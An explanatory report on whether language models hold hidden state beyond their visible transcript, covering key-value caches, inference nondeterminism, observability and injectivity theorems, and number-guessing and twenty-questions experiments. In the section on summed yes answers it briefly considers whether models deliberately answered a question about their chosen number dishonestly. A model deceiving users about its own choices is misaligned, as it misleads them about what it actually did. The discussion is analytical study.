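# Hidden state or visible context: testing whether a language model keeps anything beyond its transcript

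## The two claims and what a language model carries from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People often talk as if a model kept something in mind during a conversation, such as the position in a chess game, the plot of a story, or a secret. This mixes two claims. The stronger claim is that the system holds information that the text of the conversation doesn't determine. The much weaker claim is that the system works something out from the text.

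A guessing game shows the difference. A user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and the chatbot replies that it has thought of one. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on nearly the same exchange in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. The number does not appear in the conversation until the user later asks for it and the chatbot answers "7". The question is whether anything stored the 7 between the two replies.

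### From one token to the next

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Training sets its weights, billions of numbers that then stay the same in every conversation. The network combines the incoming tokens with the weights layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The final activations give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens so far.

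After the network computes probabilities for the next token, a separate step called the sampler selects one. It draws a token at random according to those probabilities or, at a "temperature" setting of 0, takes the most probable one. Any randomness enters at this step. The system then adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes the causal order: the token history determines the model's state, the state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and selection then produces a token.

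At each step, the model's last layer outputs a vector, a long list of numbers, which the system reduces to one word. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning in language models, points out that this discards anything else in the vector, such as several plausible next steps. Some experimental systems avoid the loss by feeding the vector back into the model in place of a word. The vectors fed back this way are called a recurrent latent state.

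Ordinary models do keep some intermediate results, though. Most current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the comparisons into weightings α, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the notation of *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, the result is

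oₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ.

The system has already computed the keys and values of the first t−1 tokens in earlier steps, so it can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The cache uses memory but saves a great deal of computation. *Prompt Cache* (2023) explains that caching does not affect the model's accuracy because the computation at each position uses nothing that comes later in the text, so adding a token at the end cannot change any existing entry.

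### The two claims

Neither claim has a standard name, so this report calls the stronger one "map-beyond-transcript" and the weaker one "map-in-context". The beyond-transcript claim is that two runs of one model with the same visible transcript can be in different states, and that the difference changes what comes next. The visible transcript is the set of tokens that a given observer can read. The in-context claim is that the model computes a representation of a situation from the tokens in its context. For example, a list of chess moves fixes the position on the board even if nobody has written the position out, and a network might reconstruct that position in its activations.

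The beyond-transcript claim has an exact form. Hold the weights fixed. Let V be the visible transcript, Y the next output, and Z anything else that the system may be carrying. The claim is that for some Z

I(Z; Y | V) = H(Y | V) − H(Y | Z, V) > 0.

H(Y | V) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once someone knows the transcript, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y | Z, V) is the uncertainty that remains once this person also learns Z. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information about the output that Z adds to the transcript. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, use the same quantity in their definition of a "thought", with the model's internal state in place of Z.

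Suppose a system draws a number from 1 to 10 with equal probabilities, writes it to a private file, and reads it out when the user asks. Someone who has only the transcript faces ten equally likely answers, an uncertainty of log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Reading the file as well removes that uncertainty, so the file adds about 3.3 bits of information beyond the transcript.

Suppose instead, generously, that a plain transformer with all its tokens visible gives each of the ten numbers a probability of exactly one tenth. The transcript again leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty. An observer who inspected every activation and cache entry just before the answer would find the same ten equal probabilities as in any other run with this transcript. The uncertainty with Z is therefore also 3.3 bits, and the difference is 0. The 7 came from the sampler. The state of such a model adds no information to the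 input tokens because, as Jahrens and Martinetz explain, those tokens completely determine it.

The two systems look the same to a user who plays once. Shkolnikov proposes a test to tell them apart. The tester runs the game many times at temperature 0 up to the request to reveal the number, and switches on random sampling only for the reply. Every run is in the same state until the reply, so any variation in the answers must arise during the reply. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later answer as proof of an earlier choice.

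Real models do not spread their answers evenly. Huang and colleagues found a marked preference for 7, and an uneven choice carries fewer bits even when a system stores it. If the private file held 7 in 60% of runs and each of the other nine numbers equally often in the rest, it would add about 2.2 bits. If it held 7 every time, it would add nothing, because the transcript alone would then predict the answer. Jahrens and Martinetz intend this result, because they want to separate a choice from a reflex or a fixed habit.

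The random seed is a harder case. Samplers usually run on pseudo-random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value, the seed. Fixing the seed determines the entire conversation, including the 7, before the user has asked for anything. Taken literally, the formula therefore allows the seed to count as a Z worth 3.3 bits. Jahrens and Martinetz reply that such a choice is not robust, because the same seed may yield a different choice if the conversation is branched just before the answer, or if "what did you choose?" is reworded as "what is your choice?" That seems a good reason to exclude the seed from Z. Z should be something that goes into the computation of the next-token probabilities, whereas the sampler uses its random numbers after those probabilities have been computed. With that restriction, the plain transformer stays at 0 bits.

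The formula can't test the in-context claim. If the activations contain a chess position, the moves in the transcript determine it, so I(Z; Y | V) stays at 0 however detailed the position is. A zero is therefore not evidence against the claim. The activations can't contain more information about the position than the moves and the weights together supply, but the network can change the form of that information. Information that is spread over forty moves in the transcript may appear in the activations in a form that a probe can read. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations.

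### Does the cache count as memory?

Writers on transformers disagree about whether the key-value cache counts as memory. Some say it does, because it stores numbers from one token to the next that the user never sees. Others disagree, because a system that discarded its cache would compute the same numbers again from the text. The formal statement supports the second view as long as the cache is exact, since the tokens then determine every entry and the cache adds no information. In actual machines, the cached numbers do not always exactly match the recomputed ones.

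Rounding is one reason that computation with a cache can give different results from computation without one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the terms, and the two methods add them in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the methods on three small open models at 16-bit precision and got different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs. At 32-bit precision, in a check with 600 examples per model, no token changed. The size of the 16-bit effect is doubtful. The average KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is above 10 in their main experiment, but the 16-bit figure is only about 0.11 in their comparison of 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding alone hardly accounts for the larger number. The 32-bit result still supports the view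 that cached and uncached computation are mathematically equivalent.

Other people's requests can also affect a model's output, because a server processes many requests together and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company's engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were identical. Strictly speaking, batch size is a Z that the transcript does not fix, but it is noise with no connection to any number that a chatbot claims to have chosen.

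A much larger exception arises in some serving systems, which reuse the cache entries for a passage after the text in front of it has changed and recompute only a small share of them. The remaining entries still derive from an earlier prompt. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Request Order Matters* with Qwen3-8B, an open model, at temperature 0. Each prompt contained 84 short financial records, one of which changed from request to request, and the task was to copy details from one record. The researchers sent the same prompts in five different orders. With a standard method that recomputed 5% of the reusable tokens, the answers to an identical prompt differed in 69.0% of the comparisons between orders. When the system recomputed the same 5% in contiguous stretches of text, the figure fell to 26.1%. They sent requests one at a time, and repeating one order reproduced every answer,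 so neither batch size nor chance explains the variation.

Here the beyond-transcript claim is true, because the same prompt produces a different answer when the stored state is different. But this difference comes from the serving system's shortcut. If a system reuses stored state only for an exactly matching beginning of the text, the computation doesn't change. Gu and colleagues observed mistakes in a copying task, which doesn't show that a model uses the leftover state to store secrets.

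### Whose transcript?

So far, "the transcript" has had one meaning because everyone could see every token. In most deployed chatbots, users cannot see the instructions that the operator places before the conversation, which Shanahan and colleagues call the dialogue prompt. Many models also generate hidden reasoning, text that comes before the reply and that users cannot read.

A claim that a model "has hidden state" is incomplete unless it names the observer. Suppose the hidden reasoning contains a randomly sampled line saying that the number will be 4, and the system keeps this line in the model's input. For the user, whose V is the chat window, the line is a Z that adds up to 3.3 bits. For a developer with the full log, the same line is part of V and adds 0 bits. The developer sees an ordinary transformer continuing a text that contains the number. A researcher who also has the weights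 can recompute all the activations from the log and study how the 4 leads to the answer, but will not find a further variable in them.

It also matters how long the line stays in the context. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes standard chat interfaces as discarding the reasoning after each turn. In that case the 4 is gone by the time the user asks, and the model can no longer read it back as it would from a file. The remaining reply, "I have thought of a number", is the same whichever number the reasoning contained. The paper defines a "public-only chat agent" as one whose reply yₜ comes from a distribution π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where H is the public conversation so far and x is the user's new message. A reasoning model fits this definition if and only if the system discards its reasoning between turns.

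Four things that people file under "what the model has in mind" now come apart:

- Knowledge in the weights is the same in every run. A general preference for 7 belongs here.
- Some content is unwritten, yet the tokens fix it, as with the chess position. It varies between conversations but not between two runs with identical tokens.
- Some content is written down where one observer cannot read it, like the 4 in the hidden reasoning.
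- Some state remains open even given every token in the full log. An example is a number that a random-number program has saved to a file which the model has not yet opened.

The last item satisfies the beyond-transcript claim for anyone who reads the logs, while the 4 in the hidden reasoning satisfies it only for the user. Inspection resolves borderline cases. For example, Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could encode its secret in the visible dialogue. A human reader would miss the secret, but the tokens would still determine it.

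External memory and tool state, meaning files, databases, notes or environments that the model can write to and read later, can be visible context or hidden state. If the model wrote "4" into a file through a logged command, the full log contains the 4. A recurrent latent state is absent from any log of tokens, but if the model computes it from the tokens by a fixed rule, it cannot differ between two runs with the same full transcript. For it to differ, the computation must also involve some randomness or an input that the log omits.

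### Three tests

The replay test feeds a visible transcript to a fresh copy of the model and checks whether the next-token probabilities match the original's. If they match, nothing outside the transcript was affecting the output at that point. A mismatch is a reason to look for hidden state, but only after ruling out rounding and batch size, which Thinking Machines showed can by themselves make a model give different outputs for the same prompt.

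The swap test requires two runs with the same visible transcript but different hidden parts, such as a private file containing a 4 in one run and a 9 in the other. The researcher swaps the files and asks both systems for the number. If the answers swap too, the file controls the behaviour. If they don't, the file may exist but have no effect.

The fork test branches one conversation into several copies and checks whether their answers agree on one secret. A user can do a crude version by regenerating a reply. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot playing twenty questions will sometimes reveal a different object the second time, still consistent with all its earlier answers. In the systematic version by Baldelli and colleagues, one branch asks for the secret outright, and each of the others asks a yes-or-no question about a candidate that fits everything in the conversation up to the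 fork. The copies have to include any private store along with the visible text, or a system that does hold a secret would fail. A plain transformer that always answers 7 will also pass, so agreement is evidence of a stored choice only if the choice varies from one game to the next.

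## What can be proved from the architecture

In a plain transformer, the weights and the visible tokens determine every activation. This follows from the network's design, so it can be proved without experiments. The proof also shows which design changes would make the result false.

### The context window as a shift register

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step under a fixed rule. Control engineers call such a system observable if someone who sees only its outputs can work out its starting state, and reconstructible if the outputs reveal its current state, even when the starting state stays unknown.

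In this treatment a transformer is a shift register, a row of n slots that hold the last n tokens. At each step the network, written φ, computes a score for every possible next token from the contents of the slots, and a rule π turns the scores into one token. Every stored token then moves one slot to the left, the oldest drops out, and the new token goes into the last slot:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ₊₁(t) for i < n, and xₙ(t+1) = π(φ(x(t))).

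The activations are not part of this state, because the network can compute them afresh from the slots.

According to Theorem 1, an observer who has watched t steps of output knows the contents of the last t slots, and after n steps knows the whole state. For example, suppose a four-slot register starts with A B C D, hidden from the observer. Once the model has produced E and F, the register holds C D E F, and the observer knows the last two slots. After G and H, the observer knows all four. Liu and colleagues prove this for a deterministic π, but the argument also works with random sampling, since the observer reads the chosen token and doesn't need to know how the sampler chose it.

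Someone who also knows the starting tokens, such as a developer with the full log, knows the state at every step. A user who can't see the operator's instructions doesn't, and in a model with 100,000 slots those instructions may stay in the window for another 100,000 tokens.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the paper calls the claim "relatively benign". The proof depends on the assumption that only tokens pass from one step to the next, so the theorem doesn't cover a server that reuses cache entries from an earlier prompt, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

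Theorem 2 drops this assumption. (It is Theorem 3 in the conference version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025).) A matrix K turns the scores into a vector, which goes into the last slot without becoming a token. For some choices of K and φ, the system is neither observable nor reconstructible. The proof constructs a system whose vectors stay inside a region where every point gives the same visible output, so an observer sees one unchanging symbol and cannot tell which vectors produced it.

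Such a construction shows only that a system of this kind can exist, not that any trained model with vector feedback behaves this way. The result also requires the visible output to differ from the vector that the model feeds back, although the paper writes π for both. An observer who could read the vectors would fill in the slots one at a time, as in Theorem 1. The state is hidden because a single visible token captures very little of a long vector.

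The "feelings" in the preprint's title are state trajectories that an outsider cannot observe. Liu and colleagues adapted the term, partly in jest, from an American Psychological Association dictionary definition, and say they are not suggesting that language models are sentient.

### Hidden prompts in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B

Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on two real models, GPT-2 from 2019 and LLaMA-2-7B from 2023. They added one slot in front of the register that the user cannot see, and filled it in four ways:

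- **A fixed token.** This is a one-token version of the hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot.
- **A fixed vector.** The researchers averaged the vectors of ten random tokens, so the result matches no word.
- **A one-step memory.** After each step, the slot receives a blend of the m highest-scoring candidates for the next token.
- **A fading memory.** The slot keeps half of its old content and adds half of the new blend, so earlier steps fade but never quite vanish.

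The user's prompts were sentences from a standard dataset, and the models always chose the most probable token. The researchers varied the hidden setting, collected up to 100 tokens of output each time, and looked for the largest group of settings that gave identical text. For the fixed token, they tried 100 possibilities. For the memories, the starting content was known and the hidden setting was m, which ranged from 1 to 20.

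| Hidden slot | Largest group in GPT-2 | Largest group in LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory | about 80% | about 30% |

The fading memory wasn't observable either. A 100-token text can vary in far more ways than there were hidden settings, so output length wasn't what prevented observation.

These figures come from old, small models that nobody had trained to use an extra slot, so they are weak evidence about the system prompts of current chatbots, which can contain pages of instructions. In many cases the hidden token probably had too little influence to change which word scored highest, and hidden content with no effect doesn't support the beyond-transcript claim. The other cases are more relevant to that claim. With a fixed token in GPT-2, at least 65% of the hidden tokens led to a text other than the most common one.

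An observer who can choose the input does much better. On GPT-2, the researchers used optimisation to find an input that drives the outputs for 1,000 possible hidden tokens as far apart as possible. The largest group shrank to about 1%, or ten tokens. However, the optimised input was a vector, which no user could type into a chat window. Whether some input would separate all the hidden tokens is an open problem.

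Liu and colleagues also found that two hidden prompts can produce identical text for a while and then different text. So for a user who can't see the prompt, it is true that the model keeps something beyond the transcript.

### Recovering a state and reproducing it

Theorem 2 concerns observability, which is whether an unknown state can be recovered from the outputs alone. The replay test checks whether the state can be reproduced from the weights and the transcript, which is often possible even when the outputs alone are not enough. Theorem 2 therefore does not prove that models with vector feedback satisfy the beyond-transcript claim in general.

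If a model feeds vectors back to itself without any noise, a researcher who has the weights and the prompt can obtain every vector by running the prompt through a fresh copy. Two runs with the same prompt cannot be in different states, so the beyond-transcript claim is false for this model, even if a user who sees only the prompt and the tokens cannot work out the vectors.

The reverse mistake is to conclude that a prompt wasn't hidden because it is easy to recover from the outputs. The optimised input on GPT-2 was nearly that easy to recover, but before the first output the user could not tell which of the 1,000 tokens was in the slot, and two runs with the same visible transcript could still continue differently.

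### Different prompts lead to different states

When several hidden prompts gave the same text, the vectors behind that text almost always differed. A theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect this. Determinism guarantees only that the same tokens always give the same state. A deterministic network might still give two different prompts the same state, for instance by losing track of one early word. An injective function always gives different outputs for different inputs.

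The theorem is about the final activations at the last token, the vector from which a transformer computes its next-token probabilities. With probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts up to a fixed length give different vectors. This remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

The proof starts from two prompts s and s′ and the squared distance between their final vectors, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where θ stands for the weights. Each component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making the last position attend almost entirely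 to the first token where the prompts differ.

Random initial weights then have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so this holds for all pairs at once. The result still holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume.

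The researchers looked for counterexamples in six models by running 100,000 prompts from four text collections and comparing about 5 billion pairs of final vectors. They counted two vectors as colliding if they lay less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. In a harsher test on two models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

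The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers a prompt from GPT-2 Small's activations at one layer. The algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens after the part it has already recovered until one reproduces the observed activations. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

Determinism is enough to rule out the beyond-transcript claim for a plain transformer. Injectivity adds that the final state also contains no less information than the tokens, which matters for the in-context claim. If a probe fails to find a chess position in the activations, the reason cannot be that the network has lost the moves. But injectivity is no evidence that the network has worked out the position, because the theorem holds equally for an untrained network with random weights, which has learned nothing about chess.

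The proof also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantization, or rounding to a small set of values, can create collisions. Counting shows that some collisions must exist on ordinary hardware. Suppose a final vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits. Then there are more possible prompts of 3,856 tokens than possible final vectors, so some prompts must share one. This affects the theorem as worded but doesn't cast doubt on the tests, which found wide gaps between real prompts.

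### A secret that only the public conversation could hold

Baldelli and colleagues prove that a public-only chat agent, whose replies depend only on the public conversation, cannot do what the host of a guessing game must do.

Their "private state interactive task" has two steps. First the agent privately chooses a secret s from a set D. Then, in every round t, it gives the reply R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) that the rules require, where Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and xₜ is the user's new message. In Hangman, s is a word and R gives the positions of the guessed letter. The theorem concerns two properties:

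- **Hidden-state consistency:** for some fixed secret s in D, every reply equals R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules single out one secret, the conversation remains compatible with at least one other.

The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the user has guessed the letter P, and the board shows a P followed by five blanks. "Planet" and "puzzle" both fit. The user now guesses A. If the secret is "planet", the agent must put an A in the third place. If it is "puzzle", the agent must say that there is no A. The public conversation is the same in both cases, so even an agent that chooses at random draws its reply from the same probability distribution, and one distribution cannot give two different replies with certainty.

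The argument needs a question that distinguishes the two secrets. The paper infers that such a question exists because the secrets differ, but whether this follows depends on the rules of the task. Leaving this out is harmless, since asking the agent to reveal the secret always distinguishes them.

The proof has a more serious gap. Suppose a model runs at temperature 0 and its weights always lead it to play "planet" after the same opening. It has no private store, and its replies depend only on the public conversation. All its replies fit "planet", so it is consistent. Other words also fit until the user's guesses exclude them, so the conversation leaves the secret open. The model therefore meets both definitions as written, but the proof fails at the words "if the true secret is s′", because after this opening the secret is always "planet". In an appendix, Baldelli and colleagues note that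 greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would settle on a single secret, but they don't connect this to the theorem.

An improviser, an agent with no word in mind, can also satisfy the definitions. It answers each guess so that at least one dictionary word still fits, and at the end it names such a word. Every reply in the finished game then agrees with that word. The improviser would fail a fork test, because different branches could end with different words. To exclude it, the definition of consistency must also cover the replies the agent would have given to other questions.

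With that correction, we can prove that at any point in the game, a public-only agent's secret is either determined by the weights and the visible transcript or not yet determined. Suppose the game is stopped and the agent is asked for its secret. If it would name the same word in every branch, its distribution puts all the probability on that word, and anyone with the weights and the public conversation can compute it. If the distribution covers several words, the answer differs between branches, so there was no fixed secret.

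The original proof also works when the secret varies between runs with the same public history. If a program draws one of n equally likely words and hides it from the agent, the agent names the right word with probability at most 1/n. If some words are more likely than others, the agent's best chance is the probability of the most likely word.

This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that private working memory is a necessary component for such tasks. A public-only agent could change its word from game to game. Suppose it samples its greeting, and its weights lead to "planet" after "I'm ready" and to "puzzle" after "Let's begin". The secret word varies between games but is the same in every branch of one game, and a user without the weights has no practical way to work it out. Whether actual models can do this has to be tested, and in the Hangman experiments, models without a private store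 mostly failed the fork test.

### More information or more computation

Hidden processing can give a model more computation or more information, and only added information bears on the claim that the model keeps something beyond its transcript. Working out 17 × 23 on scratch paper is added computation, since anyone who has the question can redo the working and will always get 391. If someone rolls a die behind a screen, the result is new information because nobody can work it out from the question.

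In the notation of the formal definition, where V is the visible transcript, Z is whatever else the system carries and Y is the next output,

I(Z; Y | V) ≤ H(Z | V).

Z cannot add more information about the output than there is uncertainty about Z itself. If the transcript and the weights determine Z, that uncertainty is 0, so Z adds no information beyond what they already provide.

Continuous thoughts are vectors that a model feeds back to itself as reasoning steps before it answers. Without noise, they add no information beyond the transcript V, because the model computes the first vector from V and each later one from V and the previous vector, zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, V). A hundred such steps might let a model solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but a replay that includes the steps regenerates every vector. If the system adds random noise εₖ at each step, zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, V) + εₖ, two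 runs with the same tokens can hold different vectors, so the model can hold information that is not in its transcript.

Hidden reasoning that a model samples as text can add both computation and information. At temperature 0 it adds only computation, because the same prompt gives the same reasoning. With random sampling it can also add information for a user who doesn't see it, but little of that information may affect the answer. For example, if a model words a proof differently in each run but always reaches the same answer, there is a lot of uncertainty about the reasoning Z, but none of it affects the answer Y.

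State-space models, an alternative to transformers, maintain an explicit latent state separate from their inputs and outputs, as Liu and colleagues explain. Each new token updates this state. Someone who sees only part of the text may be unable to work out the state, because an old token need not drop out after a fixed number of steps as it would from a shift register. But if the state starts from a fixed value and the updates involve no randomness, the full sequence of tokens determines it.

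The table applies this reasoning to each kind of system. It assumes exact arithmetic.

| System | What the state depends on | Can the beyond-transcript claim be true? | Which test applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, all tokens visible | Weights and visible tokens | No | Replay |
| Hidden system prompt | Visible tokens and the operator's instructions | Yes for a user, if the instructions vary; no for a reader of the full log | Swap the instructions |
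| Hidden reasoning, kept between turns | Visible tokens and sampled hidden text | Yes for a user; no for a reader of the full log | Swap the hidden text, or fork with the text copied into each branch |
| Hidden reasoning, discarded after each turn | At the start of a new turn, only the public conversation | Not from one turn to the next; within a turn, yes for a user | Replay or fork at the start of a turn |
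| State-space model | Starting state and all tokens so far | No, if the starting state is fixed and all tokens are visible | Replay from the first token |
| Continuous thoughts without noise | Weights and tokens, through extra steps | No, if all tokens are visible | Replay, including the latent steps |
| Continuous thoughts with noise | Tokens and random noise | Yes, even for a reader of the full log | Swap the vectors |
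| External memory or tools | Tokens and the stored contents | Yes for a user; for a reader of the full log, only if the store holds something the log omits | Swap the stored contents |

### Rounding on real servers

The "no" entries in the table hold only approximately on real machines, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. In an example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a change in the last bit usually has no effect on the text, but it can reverse the order of the two most probable tokens when they are almost tied. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ too.

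This happens often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems. Although the model always chose the most probable token, over 90% of the examples gave different outputs in different computing configurations when the model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the share fell to 2.2%. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with another 16-bit format, FP16, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark.

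These percentages make the exception look larger than it is, because they count any difference in the text, and a single near-tie is enough to produce one. As Thinking Machines point out, one user's request doesn't pass any content to another's. A server given exactly the same set of requests also produces the same outputs.

In a replay test, the tester should feed in the original tokens and compare the probabilities at each position. If the model generated the text again instead, rounding could flip a near-tie between two tokens and change everything after it. The tester should also repeat the replay with several batch sizes, or with 32-bit numbers, to learn how much margin to allow for rounding.

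Continuous thoughts may need a wider margin for rounding error. When a model chooses a token, it discards small rounding differences unless the top candidates are nearly tied. A continuous thought is a vector that goes straight back into the model, so it carries those differences into the next step, where they may shrink or grow.

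## Asking a model about a secret choice it says it made

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot answering the questions never picks an object, and instead generates each answer to fit the answers already in the conversation. They use the term "superposition" for the set of objects that remain possible, which shrinks with each new answer.

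Shanahan and colleagues base this on what happens when a user regenerates the reveal, which is the crude fork test that any user can run. If the first reply names a violin, the next may name a guitar, which also fits the chatbot's earlier answers. According to Shanahan and colleagues, this could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. They add that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by recording an object in an internal monologue that the user can't see.

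The argument is broadly sound, but it depends on frequencies that the paper doesn't give. A model with "violin" written in its context could still occasionally name a guitar, because the sampler sometimes draws an unlikely token. One odd reveal therefore proves little, but a wide spread of answers over many regenerations is hard to reconcile with a stored object. Consistent answers are also weak evidence that the model stored one. If earlier answers have established that the object is the smallest bowed instrument in an orchestra, a chatbot that never chose anything will also keep naming the violin.

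*Demystifying the oracle (2026)* describes a web application that lets students play a reduced version of the game against a model. The paper compares this game to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, in which the object emerges only from the questions and answers.

### Adding up the yes answers

Limiting the guessing game to ten numbers lets researchers ask about every number and count the answers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 this way in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, an earlier version of their paper on latent state persistence. They gave each model the opening of the game, up to the assistant's claim to have thought of a number between 1 and 10, and then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 7. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always from the same starting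 conversation and at temperature 1.

If a player picks the number n with probability pₙ and answers honestly, the player says Yes to "Is it n?" with probability pₙ. The player always has exactly one number, so

P(Yes to 1) + P(Yes to 2) + … + P(Yes to 10) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1.

The sum is 1 even for a player who strongly prefers 7. A sum far from 1 means the player had no number or didn't answer honestly.

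| Model | Sum | Yes answers in 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 | 239 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 | 217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 | 93 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 41 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and five others | 0 | 0 |

Seven models never said Yes to any number. Huang and colleagues rejected the possibility that these models had a number and lied about it, arguing that language models generally follow instructions and don't deliberately deceive. But the user had told the model not to reveal the number, and saying Yes to "Is it 7?" reveals it. So a model could answer No because it was following that instruction. A sum of 0 shows that a model didn't both store a number and answer honestly, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked a number or answered dishonestly.

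A sum near 1 is even harder to interpret, because a model that stores nothing can score exactly 1 by answering Yes whenever the question mentions 7 and No otherwise. Huang and colleagues suggest using the score to identify machines in a Turing test, but this model would pass.

The score has little to do with storage, since changing the sampling temperature alone can change it. At temperature 0.1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.985. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds of an answer to the tenth power. As an invented example, suppose that at temperature 1 a model says Yes to 7 in 60% of runs and to each of four other numbers in 12%, for a sum of 1.08. At temperature 0.1, the odds of a Yes to 7 rise from 1.5 to about 58, so the model says Yes 98% of the time. The other four numbers fall to practically 0, and the sum is now 0.98. The model now looks as if it had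 chosen a number and was answering honestly, but its activations are the same at both temperatures because only the sampler has changed.

GPT-4o's sum also moved away from 1 when the researchers changed the range of numbers. It was 2.180 for numbers from 1 to 3, 1.600 for 1 to 5, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.080 for 1 to 20. With three numbers to choose from, the model answered Yes to each about 73% of the time on average, whereas an honest player who had picked one number would answer Yes only to that number. The sum of 1.085 for the range up to 10 therefore looks like a coincidence.

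The experimenters wrote the assistant's claim to have thought of a number, and the models generated nothing before the question. All 2,000 runs of a model therefore had the same tokens up to the question, and a plain transformer had to be in the same state in all of them, apart from rounding. The experiment could not have detected a number that varied from run to run, because nothing in the set-up could have produced one. It is in effect a fork test with one branch for each number, and most of the models failed it.

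The scripted reply matters more for reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. If such a model had written its own reply, it might first have written "I'll take 4" in its hidden reasoning. Because the reply was scripted, the model could only start reasoning after reading the question. We can't infer from its low score whether it would have chosen a number in the earlier turn, or whether the system would have kept that reasoning for the next turn.

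### Contradictions about an imagined object

In their second game, Huang and colleagues looked for contradictions over a long conversation. They told a model to think of an object, then asked up to 250 questions, each comparing the object with one of 60 familiar things by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A trial ended when the model contradicted itself, for example if it said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

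GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173. GPT-4o-mini most often did so after 20 to 30 questions, and GPT-4o after 30 to 40.

A person with an object in mind can compare each question with that object and forget the earlier answers. A model without an object has to check each new answer against all the old ones, which becomes harder as the list grows. Huang and colleagues predicted that models without an object would eventually contradict themselves, and that models better at handling long texts would take longer to do so. The results fit both predictions.

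A control in the 2026 version of the paper undermines the inference. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 trials when the prompt included the object at every step. Supplying the object prevented few of the failures, so most of them must have a cause other than the lack of a stored object.

One likely cause is the length of the game, because even rare mistakes add up over 250 questions. If every mistake led to a contradiction, an average of one mistake per 160 questions would make a model fail 79% of its trials, which is GPT-4o's failure rate in the control. The real rate of mistakes may be higher, since some wrong answers don't contradict anything.

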